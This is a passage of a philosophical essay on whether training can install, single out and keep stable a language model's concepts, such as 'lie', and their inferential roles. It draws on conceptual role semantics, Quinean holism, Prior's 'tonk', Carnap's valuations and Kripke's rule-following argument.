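# Whether training can fix a model's concepts and their inferential roles

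## Concepts, inferential roles and three senses of fixing them

A concept is what a thinker uses to sort cases and draw inferences about them. Someone who has the concept "lie" can usually tell a lie from an honest mistake, and on hearing that a witness lied will infer that the witness didn't believe what they said. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now try to give their models particular concepts. They write documents that explain what words like "honest" or "harm" should cover, and train the models on those documents and on examples of the behaviour they want. Whether such training can give a model a chosen concept, along with the inferences that belong to it, is partly an experimental question, but it also depends on an older philosophical question about what it is to have a concept.

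"Lie" is a good test case because its inferences are familiar but can be easy to get wrong. From "she lied that p", where p stands for any claim, one may infer that she asserted p and believed p false, but not that p is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) illustrates this with a story by Jean-Paul Sartre. A prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, tells his interrogators that his comrade Gris is hiding in the cemetery. He believes Gris is somewhere else, but Gris happens to be in the cemetery. On the traditional definition, a person lies if she makes a statement she believes false to someone else and intends that person to believe it, so Ibbieta lied even though his statement was true. The Oxford English Dictionary's definition requires a false statement, so on that definition he did not lie.

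No definition of lying is universally accepted. The traditional definition requires a statement but not an assertion. Suppose a man with no girlfriend says "Yeah, right, I have a girlfriend" in an ironic tone, hoping his friend will believe that he has one. He lies on the traditional definition, although he asserts nothing. The inference from "she lied" to "she asserted p" holds for a slightly narrower concept that excludes this case, so anyone training a model on "lie" has to decide which concept to aim at.

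### Inferential role

The inferential role of a concept consists of the inferences that lead to applying it and those that follow from applying it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* uses "brother" as a simple example. One infers "x is a brother" from "x is a male sibling", and "x has parents" from "x is a brother". Similarly, one might infer "she lied to him" from the facts that she told him the shop was shut, knew it was open and wanted him to stay at home. From "she lied to him", one can infer "she believed it was open", and perhaps also "I should check what she tells me tomorrow". That last inference looks optional in a way the others don't, and philosophers disagree about which inferences, if any, a person must draw to have the concept.

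The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who arguably first put inference at the centre of the theory of meaning, counted more than inference as part of an inferential role. Sellars (1974), in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, lists three kinds of patterned behaviour that any language needs. In a language-entry transition, a speaker responds to something she perceives with suitable words, as when she sees a red object and says "This is red". In an intra-linguistic move, she goes from words to other words in patterns of valid inference. In a language-departure transition, she says "I will now raise my hand" and raises it. The use of "lie" involves all three. A mother makes an entry transition when she sees her son wipe jam off his chin while he denies having touched the jar, and thinks "he's lying". She makes an intra-linguistic move when she infers that he knows he touched it. Someone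 who thinks "that would be a lie, so I won't say it" and then keeps quiet makes a departure transition.

In Sellars's view, learners get these patterns from trainers, such as parents, who know the rules and reinforce the utterances that fit them. The child conforms to the rules before grasping any of them, and only later can she criticise other speakers and herself. Sellars thought most of the important patterns were negative, in that the child learns to avoid combinations such as "It is raining and it is not raining". Gauker (2025) objects that Sellars never clearly explains what the moves and transitions are. The objection has some force, because Sellars treats a move both as a tendency that training has produced and as something that ought to happen. Later philosophers disagree about which of the two gives words their meaning.

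They disagree within a shared view, conceptual role semantics, which holds that an expression or thought gets its content from its role in someone's language or thinking. Gilbert Harman's version, which appears in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, is based on dispositions. The role covers perception, inference and the practical reasoning that ends in action, and it includes relations to things in the world. If P immediately implies Q for someone, and she accepts P and considers whether Q, she is strongly disposed to accept Q unless she gives up P. Harman adds that other factors can override the disposition, and that people sometimes go on believing things they know to be inconsistent because they see no good way to resolve the inconsistency.

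Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, limits the inferential role to what happens inside the thinker and adds a separate, external factor that ties words to what they refer to. The internal role is causal. Suppose a brain, or any other system, contains the symbols "Felix is a cat → Felix is an animal". The arrow means "if… then" provided that adding "Felix is a cat" tends to make the system write "Felix is an animal", adding "Felix is not an animal" tends to make it block "Felix is a cat", and so on. Block calls the approach more of a framework than a theory, and concedes that its crucial question, what counts as the same role, is still open.

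Robert Brandom starts from norms. In *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* (2018), he describes making a claim as committing oneself, and understanding a claim as knowing what it commits the speaker to, what would entitle her to it and what is incompatible with it. MacFarlane (2009), in *Pragmatism and Inferentialism*, explains this as a game in which every speaker keeps score on every other. If Tom asserts that boysenberries are red, Jill also counts "boysenberries are colored" among his commitments, even if he has never thought of it. If he has also said that they are blue, she counts him as entitled to neither claim. Similarly, someone who says that Dana lied is also committed to "Dana believed otherwise". MacFarlane objects that these rules for keeping score don't settle what Tom should infer, because if a consequence is unwelcome, he may do better to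 withdraw his original claim.

The choice between dispositions and norms matters in practice for language models. A tester who asks a model thousands of questions can find out what it tends to conclude, but those tendencies alone don't show which conclusions are mistakes. *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (Block 1997) raises this as a general difficulty. People who have the concept "dog" are disposed to misapply it to coyotes, so their dispositions include errors, and something has to separate the errors from the rest. Saul Kripke pressed the same worry with an invented rival to addition. Similarly, a model that calls an honest mistake a lie might be misusing the ordinary concept or correctly using an unusual one. A developer can hold the model to a standard written in advance, which is a small-scale version of Brandom's approach, but the developer then supplies the norm.

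### Concepts, beliefs and definitions

Having a concept differs from having a belief that uses it. Two jurors can disagree about whether a witness lied or was confused only because they share the concept of lying. Harman's example in the University of Hong Kong excerpts is the possible belief that you have bathed in Coca-Cola. Hardly anyone has held this belief and it plays no regular role in anyone's thinking, yet its content is clear because it comes from the concepts in the belief. So a developer who gets a model to accept "the witness lied" has changed a belief. The model may already have had the concept of lying, or it may still lack the concept and be repeating a sentence.

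Having a concept doesn't require a definition either. Block gives the example of Newtonian mechanics, where students don't learn "force" and "mass" from definitions in independent terms, because there are none. They learn to use the words together by solving problems. English speakers are in much the same position with "lie", and many who would give the dictionary definition if asked might hesitate over whether Ibbieta lied. An accurate definition is even weaker evidence of having the concept in a language model than in a person, because the model was trained on text containing many definitions and can reproduce one without using it to classify any cases.

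### How developers make a language model

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes text, split into words and pieces of words called tokens, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine those probabilities. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly and slightly adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The model learns "lie" the same way as any other word, by getting better at predicting the text around it in court reports, novels, family quarrels and philosophy papers.

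Some developers then continue the same kind of training on documents about a specification, a written account of how the model should behave and why. The documents may be essays, stories or question-and-answer pages about an assistant that does not lie, with explanations of what counts as lying. The model learns to predict text about such an assistant, but it may not yet answer like one.

In fine-tuning on demonstrations, the developer collects conversations in which the assistant replies as it should and trains the model to predict those replies. In reinforcement learning, the model instead generates its own replies, a grader scores them, and the algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring replies more probable. The grader may be a person, a second model that imitates people's ratings, a model that compares the reply with the specification, or a program that checks the answer to an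 arithmetic problem. Developers vary the order of these stages and often mix them. The weights normally stay fixed after release, so what a user types affects the output in that conversation but doesn't change the model.

Sellars's picture of the child fits reinforcement learning surprisingly well, and he even uses the word "reinforcement", but it fits the whole training process less well. His child starts by making noises and learns to talk about rules along the way, whereas a model has been trained on a vast amount of text about lying, including arguments over how to define it, before anyone rewards it for telling the truth.

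### What "the model infers q from p" can mean

Suppose a model reads "Dana lied to Omar that the shop was shut" and is asked whether Dana believed the shop was open. If it answers yes, it has in one sense inferred a fact about Dana's belief. This sense concerns only outputs, and a single answer is poor evidence for it, because a model that says yes to everything would give the same answer. The tester also needs a contrasting case, such as "Dana told Omar, by mistake, that the shop was shut", where the answer should change. The tester is looking for a disposition, a pattern across possible inputs, and can only sample it because many of those inputs will never be typed.

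Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the inference may appear there in words, for example "Lying requires disbelief, so Dana believed the shop was open." This written inference may not have produced the answer, since the model might have given the same reply with that line deleted. Sellars describes two characters, Jones and Smith. Jones goes straight from "All men are mortal" to "No non-mortals are men". Smith reasons that he is entitled to the first sentence and that this entitles him to the second, and then states the second. Both end up saying the same words, but Sellars counts only Jones as inferring one from the other, because Smith has reasoned about what he may say. A model that looks up the clause on lying in its specification and answers accordingly resembles Smith.

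The inference might also take place among the network's internal states, if a pattern of activity that represents Dana's lying causes another that represents her disbelief. Researchers can test for this by altering the first pattern and checking whether the second pattern and the answer also change. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that conceptual role consists in how internal states relate to each other, so nobody can determine what a model means from its architecture, training data or training objective. If they are right, putting an excellent definition of "lie" into the training documents does not by itself show anything about the model's concept. Their own illustrations are less strict, since they rely on the model's outputs. For example, they write that a model has acquired some important pieces of the role if it assigns a high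 probability to "postage stamps" being "affixed" to "letters".

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller objected with the example of an octopus that learns to use words by eavesdropping on two people but still could not pick out a coconut. Piantadosi and Hill reply that reference is one optional part of a concept's role, which matters for some concepts and hardly at all for others. This reply seems fairly strong for "lie", because lies have no typical look and most of what one needs to know about them concerns what people say, believe and intend, which text describes at length. Harman would still want the role to extend to perception and action, and a system that only reads and writes perceives and acts only in a limited way.

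### Install, single out, keep stable

"Fixing" a concept through training can mean at least three things. Training might install the concept, so that the model sorts cases by it and draws the inferences that go with it. It might single the concept out from rivals that agree with it on most cases. Or it might keep the concept stable, so that the model still uses it after a long conversation or further training. Success in one sense doesn't guarantee success in the others, as a few invented cases show. In each case, the developer wants the model to have the concept of lying that counts Ibbieta as having lied, which requires the speaker to believe the statement is false but doesn't require it to be false.

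Suppose that in every demonstration of a lie, the speaker's statement is false and she also believes it false. The finished model happens to come out as the developer hoped: it classes Ibbieta as a liar, doesn't class honest mistakes as lies, and draws the right conclusions about belief. Training has installed the concept without singling it out, because the demonstrations fit the dictionary's concept equally well. A second training run on the same data, from a different random starting point, might have produced the dictionary's concept instead.

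Now suppose the specification says that whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, so a statement that turns out to be true can still be a lie, and it includes a worked case like Ibbieta's. The model recites this clause whenever a user asks for it. But when given fifty new cases, it labels every false statement a lie, including honest mistakes. The clause identifies the intended concept for any competent reader, but training has failed to give the model that concept.

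In the last case, the demonstrations do separate belief from truth, and the model handles Ibbieta and the honest slips correctly. A year later, another team fine-tunes it on fact-checking records that label any false claim a "lie", and it begins to call mistaken weather forecasts lies. The developer had installed the right concept and singled it out, but did not keep it stable. A model could also have a stable but wrong concept, if it treated every falsehood as a lie from the start and went on doing so through every later round of training.

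## Which inferences make a concept the concept it is

The developer in these examples had already decided that a lie can be true. Anyone who trains a model on a concept has to make many such decisions. "She believed it was false" seems to follow from "she lied" because of what lying is, whereas "I should check what she tells me tomorrow" follows only given some beliefs about people who lie. If there is a principled way to separate such cases, a developer can list the inferences that belong to the concept and test for them. Otherwise, it is unclear what training the right concept would involve.

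### Must a lie be false, and must it aim to deceive?

Whether Ibbieta lied depends on whether "she lied that p" implies "p is false". Most philosophers say it doesn't. Thomas Carson includes falsity in both definitions the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to him, but is willing to drop it.

Ordinary speakers mostly side with the majority, though their answers depend a lot on the wording of the question. Suppose Karen believes her children swam in a neighbour's pool but tells him they didn't, which happens to be true. When experimenters ask whether Karen lied, about seven in ten English speakers say yes. When they offer a choice between "really lied" and "only thought she lied", more than eight in ten pick the second. But more than half of those who picked it said, when asked what they had meant, that Karen did lie. So the simple question is probably the better guide. Still,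 about a quarter of speakers say that Karen didn't lie, and it would be odd to conclude that they lack the concept of lying.

The inference from "he lied" to "he meant to deceive" is harder to judge. Carson describes a student who tells a dean that he didn't cheat on an exam, although he knows the dean knows he did. The student isn't trying to change the dean's mind. He denies cheating because the dean only punishes students who confess. In another of Carson's cases, a frightened witness gives false testimony that he doesn't intend anyone to believe. Philosophers call such statements bald-faced lies. If they are lies, the traditional definition of lying is too narrow, because it requires an intent to deceive.

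Philosophers who count bald-faced lies as lies need some other way to separate lying from joking and acting. Carson proposes that a liar warrants the truth of what he says, which means that he promises, at least implicitly, that it is true. But Carson also holds that it makes no sense to warrant a claim unless one is inviting people to rely on it, and the student isn't inviting the dean to rely on anything. Roy Sorensen defines lying more simply, as asserting what one does not believe. But he never fully defines assertion, and some critics deny that bald-faced lies are assertions at all.

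If we accept Carson's own verdict on the student, the definitions disagree as follows:

| Case | Traditional definition | Oxford English Dictionary | Carson | Sorensen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibbieta says something he believes false, but it is true | lie | not a lie | not a lie | lie |
| The student denies cheating to a dean who knows he cheated | not a lie | not a lie | lie | lie |
| A man with no girlfriend ironically says he has one, hoping his friend will believe it | lie | lie | not a lie | not a lie |

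These three cases distinguish all four definitions in the table. A developer could not distinguish any of the definitions by collecting honest mistakes, because an honest mistake is not a lie under any of them.

The handbook chapter *Bald-Faced Lies* summarises experiments in which ordinary speakers often judged such statements to be both lies and deceptive. These speakers may still infer "he meant to deceive" from "he lied". The student is a counterexample only for people who agree that he isn't trying to deceive anyone.

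A few philosophers also build wrongness into the concept of lying. For the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius, a lie violates the hearer's right to judge freely, so a false statement to a robber isn't a lie. Critics call this view morally lax because it doesn't count some blameworthy deceptions as lies. This matters to developers too, because a model with Grotius's concept could follow an instruction never to lie and still deceive anyone it judged to have no right to the truth.

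### All of the inferences or none

These disputes might have answers that nobody has found yet. A more general argument suggests that there is nothing to find. It starts from a claim by the American philosopher W. V. Quine, and Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore turned it against theories of inferential role in 1992:

1. What makes a concept the concept it is includes at least some of the inferences a thinker draws with it.
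2. No principled line separates the inferences that make it that concept from those that merely reflect the thinker's beliefs.
3. If some inferences count, and no principled line picks them out, then all of them count.
4. So every inference a thinker draws with a concept helps to make it the concept it is.

Philosophers used to call "all bachelors are unmarried" analytic, meaning that it is true because of what its words mean. Quine argued in 1951 that no line separates such statements from others, because every explanation of "analytic" relied on synonymy, definition or something else that needed explaining in the same way. He also argued that beliefs are tested against evidence as a group, so when a prediction fails, people can choose which belief to give up, and any belief might eventually be given up. Hilary Putnam later gave the example of kinetic energy. Physicists treated "kinetic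 energy is half the mass times the square of the speed" almost as a definition until Einstein replaced the formula, and they still went on talking about kinetic energy.

The argument's conclusion, usually called holism, is hard to accept. Two jurors who disagree about whether liars blush would have different concepts of lying, so they couldn't straightforwardly disagree about whether the witness lied. Teaching a model one new fact about liars would give it a new concept of lying, so a developer could never keep that concept stable.

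Fodor and Lepore therefore advised giving up the first premise. In Fodor's theory, a concept gets its content from a lawful causal connection with the things it applies to, not from any of the thinker's inferences. This is easier to believe about "cat" than about "lie". A lie looks and sounds like any other statement, and people usually detect one by working out what the speaker knew. Fodor can reply that such inferences only maintain the connection between lies and thoughts about lies, as a telescope maintains the connection between an astronomer and a star.

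Someone who wants to keep inferential roles can instead deny that all inferences count if there is no principled line between those that count and those that don't. No sharp line separates bald men from other men, but it doesn't follow that every man is bald. Quine, however, also doubts that there are clear cases on either side. It seems clear that the inference from "she lied" to "she said something" is more central to the concept of lying than the inference to "she blushed". Quine would say the only difference is that we are more reluctant to give up the first inference.

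Another reply is that the jurors' concepts need only be similar, not identical. Fodor and Lepore object that this assumes what it needs to explain. To say that both jurors infer "she believed it was false" from "she lied", we have to assume that they share the concepts "believe" and "false", which have inferential roles too.

They also argue that inferential roles don't combine in the way meanings do. Suppose a diplomat believes that lies told to ambassadors always come out. He will infer "it will come out" from "it was a lie told to an ambassador", but not from "it was a lie" or from "she is an ambassador". The role of "lie told to an ambassador" therefore includes an inference that comes from neither "lie" nor "ambassador", although anyone who understands the parts and the grammar can understand the phrase. The problem disappears if only the inferences that make a concept the concept it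 is count, but that requires a distinction between those inferences and the rest, which Quine says doesn't exist.

### Possession conditions, and experts who break them

Christopher Peacocke and Paul Boghossian try to say which inferences make a concept the concept it is. Peacocke specifies what a thinker must do to have a given concept, and calls this the concept's possession condition. For "and", a thinker must find three steps compelling without deriving them from anything else: from p and q to "p and q", from "p and q" to p, and from "p and q" to q. The truth table for "and" is then whichever one guarantees that these steps never lead from truth to falsehood. A possession condition for "lie" might require a thinker to go directly from "she lied that p" to "she believed p was false". Someone who draws this conclusion only after checking a definition wouldn't meet the condition.

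Boghossian is mainly interested in what entitles people to reason as they do. One example is modus ponens, the step from p and "if p then q" to q. Any argument for this rule would probably have to use it somewhere. Boghossian suggests that having the concept "if" partly consists in being disposed to reason this way, so a thinker who has the concept can be entitled to the rule without first having an argument for it. If either philosopher is right, a short list of inferences makes a concept what it is, and the rest are matters of belief.

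Timothy Williamson replies with examples of people who understand a word perfectly well but reject the supposedly compulsory inference. His best-known examples concern the sentence "every vixen is a vixen". Peter thinks that "every F is a G" is true only if there is at least one F, and he believes a conspiracy theory that foxes don't exist, so he rejects the sentence. Stephen, who has a theory about vague words, thinks that some distant ancestors of today's foxes were borderline vixens, and that "if this animal is a vixen, it is a vixen" is neither true nor false of them. He also thinks that a generalisation is true only if all its instances are, so he doesn't accept the sentence either. Both men are fluent in English and can explain their reasons.

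The example for modus ponens is a real philosopher, Vann McGee, who published a counterexample to it in 1985. Before the American presidential election of 1980, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. It was reasonable to believe two things:

- If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
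- A Republican will win.

Modus ponens gives "if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will". Yet anyone following the polls would have said that if Reagan didn't win, Carter would. Many logicians think McGee has misdiagnosed the example, but nobody doubts that he knows what "if" means.

Defenders of possession conditions can reply that Peter, Stephen and McGee still have the required dispositions, but their theories override those dispositions. McGee, for example, presumably uses modus ponens every day. Harman's account of inferential role already allows for this. Williamson responds that the disposition could fade after years of practice at overriding it, and the person would still understand the word. He thinks people understand a word by taking part in a community's use of it, and can make up for unusual use in one area by conforming in others.

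Williamson seems to have the stronger argument about "lie". Carson denies that liars must intend to deceive, and defenders of the traditional definition insist that they must, yet both sides understand the English word. So a single failed inference doesn't show that a model lacks the concept. A developer can still require that inference, but failing to draw it would show only that the model had broken the developer's rule.

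### Rules that define no concept

If a developer can choose which inferences to require, it is tempting to think that any list will define some concept or other. The logician Arthur Prior showed in 1960 that it won't. He invented a connective, "tonk", and gave it two rules. The introduction rule lets one infer "p tonk q" from p, and the elimination rule lets one infer q from "p tonk q". Now let p and q be any two sentences:

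1. p (premise)
2. p tonk q (from line 1, by the introduction rule)
3. q (from line 2, by the elimination rule)

The rules for "tonk" let one infer "Paris is in Peru" from "Dana lied". Anyone who reasoned with them could prove any claim from any other, so they don't give "tonk" a useful meaning. Prior was mocking the idea that rules of inference alone could give a word its meaning.

Nuel Belnap replied in 1962 that rules can define a connective, provided that they fit the inferences already in use. In particular, the new rules must be conservative. If a conclusion follows from some premises once the rules are added, and none of these sentences contains the new word, then the conclusion must have followed from those premises before. "Tonk" fails because its rules let one infer "Paris is in Peru" from "Dana lied", which one could not do before. "And" passes, roughly because one needs both p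 and q to infer "p and q", so inferring either one from it only returns what one already had.

Belnap's test depends on what one assumes about deduction in general. The rules for "tonk" cause a problem only when one is applied after the other, so a system that restricted how people chain inferences could tolerate both.

Outside logic, conservativeness is too strict a requirement. Suppose a community has no view about whether it is wrong to mislead strangers and then adopts Grotius's word "lie". Its members can now infer "he lied" from "he misled the stranger by saying something he thought false", and then infer "he did wrong", which contains no new word and which they couldn't infer before. This doesn't make "lie" a defective word like "tonk". Brandom accepts that ordinary concepts may support new conclusions in this way, and thinks we should ask whether the inference is a good one. A developer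 who writes rules for "lie" therefore has to defend the inferences, because no formal test can justify them.

Ulf Hlobil and Brandom have since developed a formal theory of material inferences, which are good because of their subject matter rather than their logical form. One example is "Lyon is south of Paris, so Paris is north of Lyon". Adding a premise can make many of these inferences fail. "Dana lied that the shop was shut" is a decent reason to think the shop was open, because people are usually right about such things. It stops being a good reason if we add "Dana had misread the opening hours". So falsity can belong to the inferential role of "lie" even though Ibbieta's statement was true.

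Hlobil and Brandom make this idea precise. They define the role of an inference as the whole range of additions under which it remains good, and they use such roles to define the logical words. For example, "if A then B" follows from some premises exactly when B follows from those premises together with A. In this theory, every good inference matters, yet the roles of complex sentences come from the roles of their parts. Fodor and Lepore's argument about the diplomat seemed to rule out that combination, although Hlobil and Brandom's definitions cover logical words and not phrases like "lie told to an ambassador". Because their theory concerns which inferences are good and not which ones a particular person draws, jurors with different beliefs can still be answerable to the same role.

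### When the rules leave truth conditions open

Rudolf Carnap found a different problem in 1943. Accepting every valid inference of ordinary logic may not settle when sentences containing "or" and "not" are true.

Call any way of labelling every sentence true or false a valuation. A valuation respects classical logic if it never labels the premises of a valid argument true and its conclusion false. One might hope that every valuation that does this also fits the usual truth tables, on which "p or q" is false when both parts are false, and "not p" is true when p is false. Carnap's counterexample is a valuation V that labels a sentence true if it is a tautology, such as "p or not p", and false if it is anything else. V respects classical logic, as a short proof shows:

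1. Suppose that A follows from some premises and that V labels all of them true.
2. Then all the premises are tautologies.
3. Whatever follows from tautologies is itself a tautology, so A is a tautology.
4. So V labels A true.

Neither "Dana lied" nor "Dana did not lie" is a tautology, so V labels both false. But "either Dana lied or she did not" is a tautology, so V labels it true. Under V, then, an "or" sentence can be true when both its parts are false, and a sentence and its negation can both be false. Only "and" keeps its usual truth table, because "A and B" is a tautology exactly when A and B both are.

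Saul Kripke's doubts about rule-following concern the finite number of cases a learner has met. Carnap's valuation agrees with all of the infinitely many valid inferences, so extra examples of valid reasoning wouldn't help.

One repair is to allow arguments with several conclusions. "Γ ⊢ Δ" then means that the sentences in Γ can't all be true while those in Δ are all false. The rule for "or" becomes

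p or q ⊢ p, q

and V breaks it when q is "not p", since V labels the left side true and both sentences on the right false. A further rule, "⊢ p, not p" with nothing on the left, requires at least one of p and "not p" to be true. Its counterpart, "p, not p ⊢" with nothing on the right, excludes another odd valuation, on which every sentence is true. Together with the usual rules from p to "p or q" and from q to "p or q", these fix the truth tables for both words.

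The drawback is that people rarely argue for several conclusions at once. A list of conclusions seems to make sense only if the comma is read as "or", which is one of the words the rules were supposed to explain. Hlobil and Brandom avoid this problem by reading such an argument as the claim that it would be incoherent to accept all the premises and reject all the conclusions.

Timothy Smiley and Ian Rumfitt use rejection more directly. They add rules for rejecting a sentence, which means answering "no" to a question like "Did Dana lie?" Anyone who rejects p and rejects q must reject "p or q", and anyone who rejects p must accept "not p". If it is right to reject a sentence exactly when it is false, V breaks both rules. Under V, it is right to reject both "Dana lied" and "Dana did not lie", but wrong to reject "either Dana lied or she did not". It is also right under V to reject "Dana lied",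 but not to accept "Dana did not lie".

This repair requires rejecting a sentence to be a different act from accepting its negation. It also assumes a link between rejection and falsity, and a critic can object that this assumption stipulates part of what the rules were meant to settle. Even so, the repair suggests that training data should include refusals to draw a conclusion, such as "No, Dana didn't lie, she was mistaken", as well as correct conclusions.

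### Whether a role can give a language model meaning

Even if a model drew all the right inferences with "lie", philosophers would disagree about whether it meant anything by the word. Piantadosi and Hill think it could mean something. They argue that text carries information about the concepts of the people who wrote it. A physicist can work out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movements, because gravity produced those movements. Similarly, a model trained to predict text might recover the conceptual roles that produced it. They also point to AlphaFold, a network that predicts protein shapes. It often arranges a protein correctly around a zinc ion, although its training data included no zinc ions.

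These analogies make it plausible that models can recover roles, but they don't show that this has happened. Piantadosi and Hill call the question empirical and the evidence so far partial. They also think meaning comes in degrees. People meant something by "water" before they knew its chemical composition, and the discovery enriched a concept they already had. In the same way, a model might mean something by "lie" while lacking some of what people know about lying.

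Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that no amount of inferential role is enough to give words meaning. They hold that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models lack such intentions. Suppose Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". It turns out to be a cricket bat. Most people would say that Sita spoke falsely, even if everyone around her took her to mean the cricket bat. So her intention settles what "bat" meant. The intention can be implicit, as long as a thought about the animal explains why she used the word.

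They then extend the point to all words, since any string of sounds or marks could mean anything in some possible language. They argue that a language model can't determine which meaning a word has, because it has learned only which tokens tend to follow which. The same kind of network can process amino acids or the brain activity of a fish, and nothing in the network determines which of these its numbers represent.

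Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply to the inferential-role theory using the example of "and". A model might always go from A and B to "A and B", and back again, but an AND-gate in an electrical circuit has the same structure, since its output is on exactly when both inputs are on. Whether this pattern amounts to conjunction depends on what A and B stand for, and it doesn't if they stand for voltages. They conclude that a model's "and" means conjunction only if the sentences it joins already express claims that could be true or false, and they believe they have shown that the model's sentences don't.

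The argument works well against anyone who thinks two rules are enough to give "and" a meaning, but less well against Piantadosi and Hill, who never claimed that "and" has its meaning in isolation. A model also relates "Dana lied" to "Dana said something", "Dana believed otherwise" and thousands of other sentences, and nothing in an AND-gate corresponds to those relations. To rule out meaning here, Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to rely on their earlier claim that sentences need intentions to have meaning, which a role theorist rejects.

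Hattiangadi and Schoubye support that claim partly by saying that a model encodes "bat" in the same way for every kind of bat. That is true only at the first step. In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) describe how later layers change a word's representation according to its context. "The bat flew out of the cave" and "the bat broke when he hit the ball" can therefore lead to different internal states. Hattiangadi and Schoubye do have a point about sentences like "a bat is stuck in the window", which alone could leave the kind of bat unclear.

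A broader classification of the dispute comes from Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* He distinguishes inferential semantics, which concerns how pieces of text relate to each other, from referential semantics, which concerns how they relate to the world. In the literature he finds five positions:

- Language models have no semantics, only patterns of word order.
- They have inferential semantics but no referential semantics, which is where he places Piantadosi and Hill.
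- They have both, because their internal states mirror the structure of the world.
- They have both, because their training data connect them to the people who used the words.
- They have inferential semantics, but only chatbots trained on human feedback can refer to things.

Søgaard argues that models have some semantics because they are too small to memorise their training data, so they must have learned relations that carry over to new text. He argues that they have reference because researchers can match the internal maps of models trained on different languages and extract a bilingual dictionary without any translated examples. That would be surprising if the models had learned only inferences within each language. But a match between English and German connects one set of words to another, and Søgaard calls the result "weak" referential semantics because it concerns representations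 of the world rather than the world itself.

Søgaard objects to the restriction to chatbots by imagining a model that feedback training leaves unchanged because it already answered perfectly. The restriction would imply that the model understands language only after training, even though its parameters are the same as before. He finds this absurd. Someone who thinks that meaning depends on history might accept it, since history also distinguishes a real banknote from a physically identical forgery. Søgaard defends a sixth position, that models have both kinds of semantics, partly because of their internal structure and partly because of their connections with speakers.

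His classification makes the disagreement with Hattiangadi and Schoubye look smaller. Inferential semantics in his sense requires little more than the right relations between pieces of text, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye could grant that models have it while denying that it amounts to meaning. They also allow that people can learn from a model's output by treating it as if a competent speaker had produced it. So even if they are right, a developer can still try to make a model's statements about lying, read as English, follow the right inferences.

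Arai and Tsugawa hope to avoid the question of intentions by using Brandom's theory, which explains meaning through public norms rather than speakers' mental states. They think reinforcement learning may supply such norms when people score the model's replies. They admit that the theory fits awkwardly with a network that works on long lists of numbers rather than sentences. Another difficulty is that every speaker in Brandom's game keeps score, but in this training only the people do, and the model might not treat its own claims as commitments. The people have also scored only a finite number of replies, while a norm for "lie" has to cover cases none of them has considered.

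## What a finite course of training leaves undetermined

In a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about rules, the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that getting from a finite course of training to the rule it is meant to teach is much harder than it looks.

### Plus and quus

Kripke's example is addition. Suppose Ada has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus":

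- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum Ada has done fits quus as well as plus. For example, she once answered 50 to 20 + 30, and 20 quus 30 is also 50.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* explains that 125 is correct in two senses. It is the sum of 68 and 57, which the sceptic doesn't dispute. It is also the correct answer to the question if Ada's "+" stands for addition, and the sceptic asks which fact about her makes it stand for that. Ada may cite anything, including a perfect record of everything she has said and thought. Kripke admits that the quus hypothesis is wild and no doubt false, but if it is false, some fact must make it false.

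Ada might reply that she learned a procedure rather than a list of answers. She adds the units, carries if necessary and moves one column to the left. But she has also used the word "carry" only a finite number of times, and the sceptic can suggest that by "carry" she meant carrying when the numbers are below 57 and writing 5 when they aren't. If she offers a rule for interpreting "carry", the sceptic can reinterpret that rule too.

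The trick works for words of any kind. The philosopher Nelson Goodman had earlier invented the word "grue", which describes a thing that is green before some time t and blue thereafter. If t is still in the future, every emerald examined so far fits "grue" as well as "green". The evidence therefore seems to support "all emeralds are grue" as well as it supports "all emeralds are green", although the two make different predictions about the color of emeralds after t. Goodman used the example to ask which predictions our evidence supports, which is a different question from Kripke's about what our words mean.

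A similar rival for "lie" is easy to make up. It applies to exactly what the developer calls lies in conversations no longer than the longest in the training data, and to every false statement in longer conversations. No training example counts against it.

### What the data leave open

Kripke's sceptic makes the metaphysical claim that no fact settles which rule Ada means. A weaker claim, about learning, is that any finite set of examples agrees with many rules, so the examples alone don't determine the rule. This weaker claim is hardly controversial, since one can draw many curves through the same ten points. How a learner extends the examples to new cases depends on the learner as well as on the data.

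Someone can accept the claim about learning and reject the metaphysical one. They might say that Ada's lessons were compatible with quus, but that Ada came to mean plus, and that some fact about her now makes this so. Conversely, solving the learning problem wouldn't satisfy the sceptic. Suppose a model trained on twenty-digit sums gives correct answers for all five-hundred-digit sums. The sceptic can still ask what makes it true that the model is adding, rather than computing a function that differs from addition at a thousand digits.

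A developer can therefore work on the learning problem without refuting Kripke. But the metaphysical question arises again when the developer wants to say which of the model's answers are mistakes, because that depends on which rule the answers are supposed to fit.

### The appeal to dispositions

The most popular reply to the sceptic is that Ada means plus because of what she would say. If someone asked her for 68 + 57, she would answer 125, and she would have given the same answer last year. This reply looks especially attractive for a language model because its weights determine how likely it is to give each possible answer, even to questions nobody ever types.

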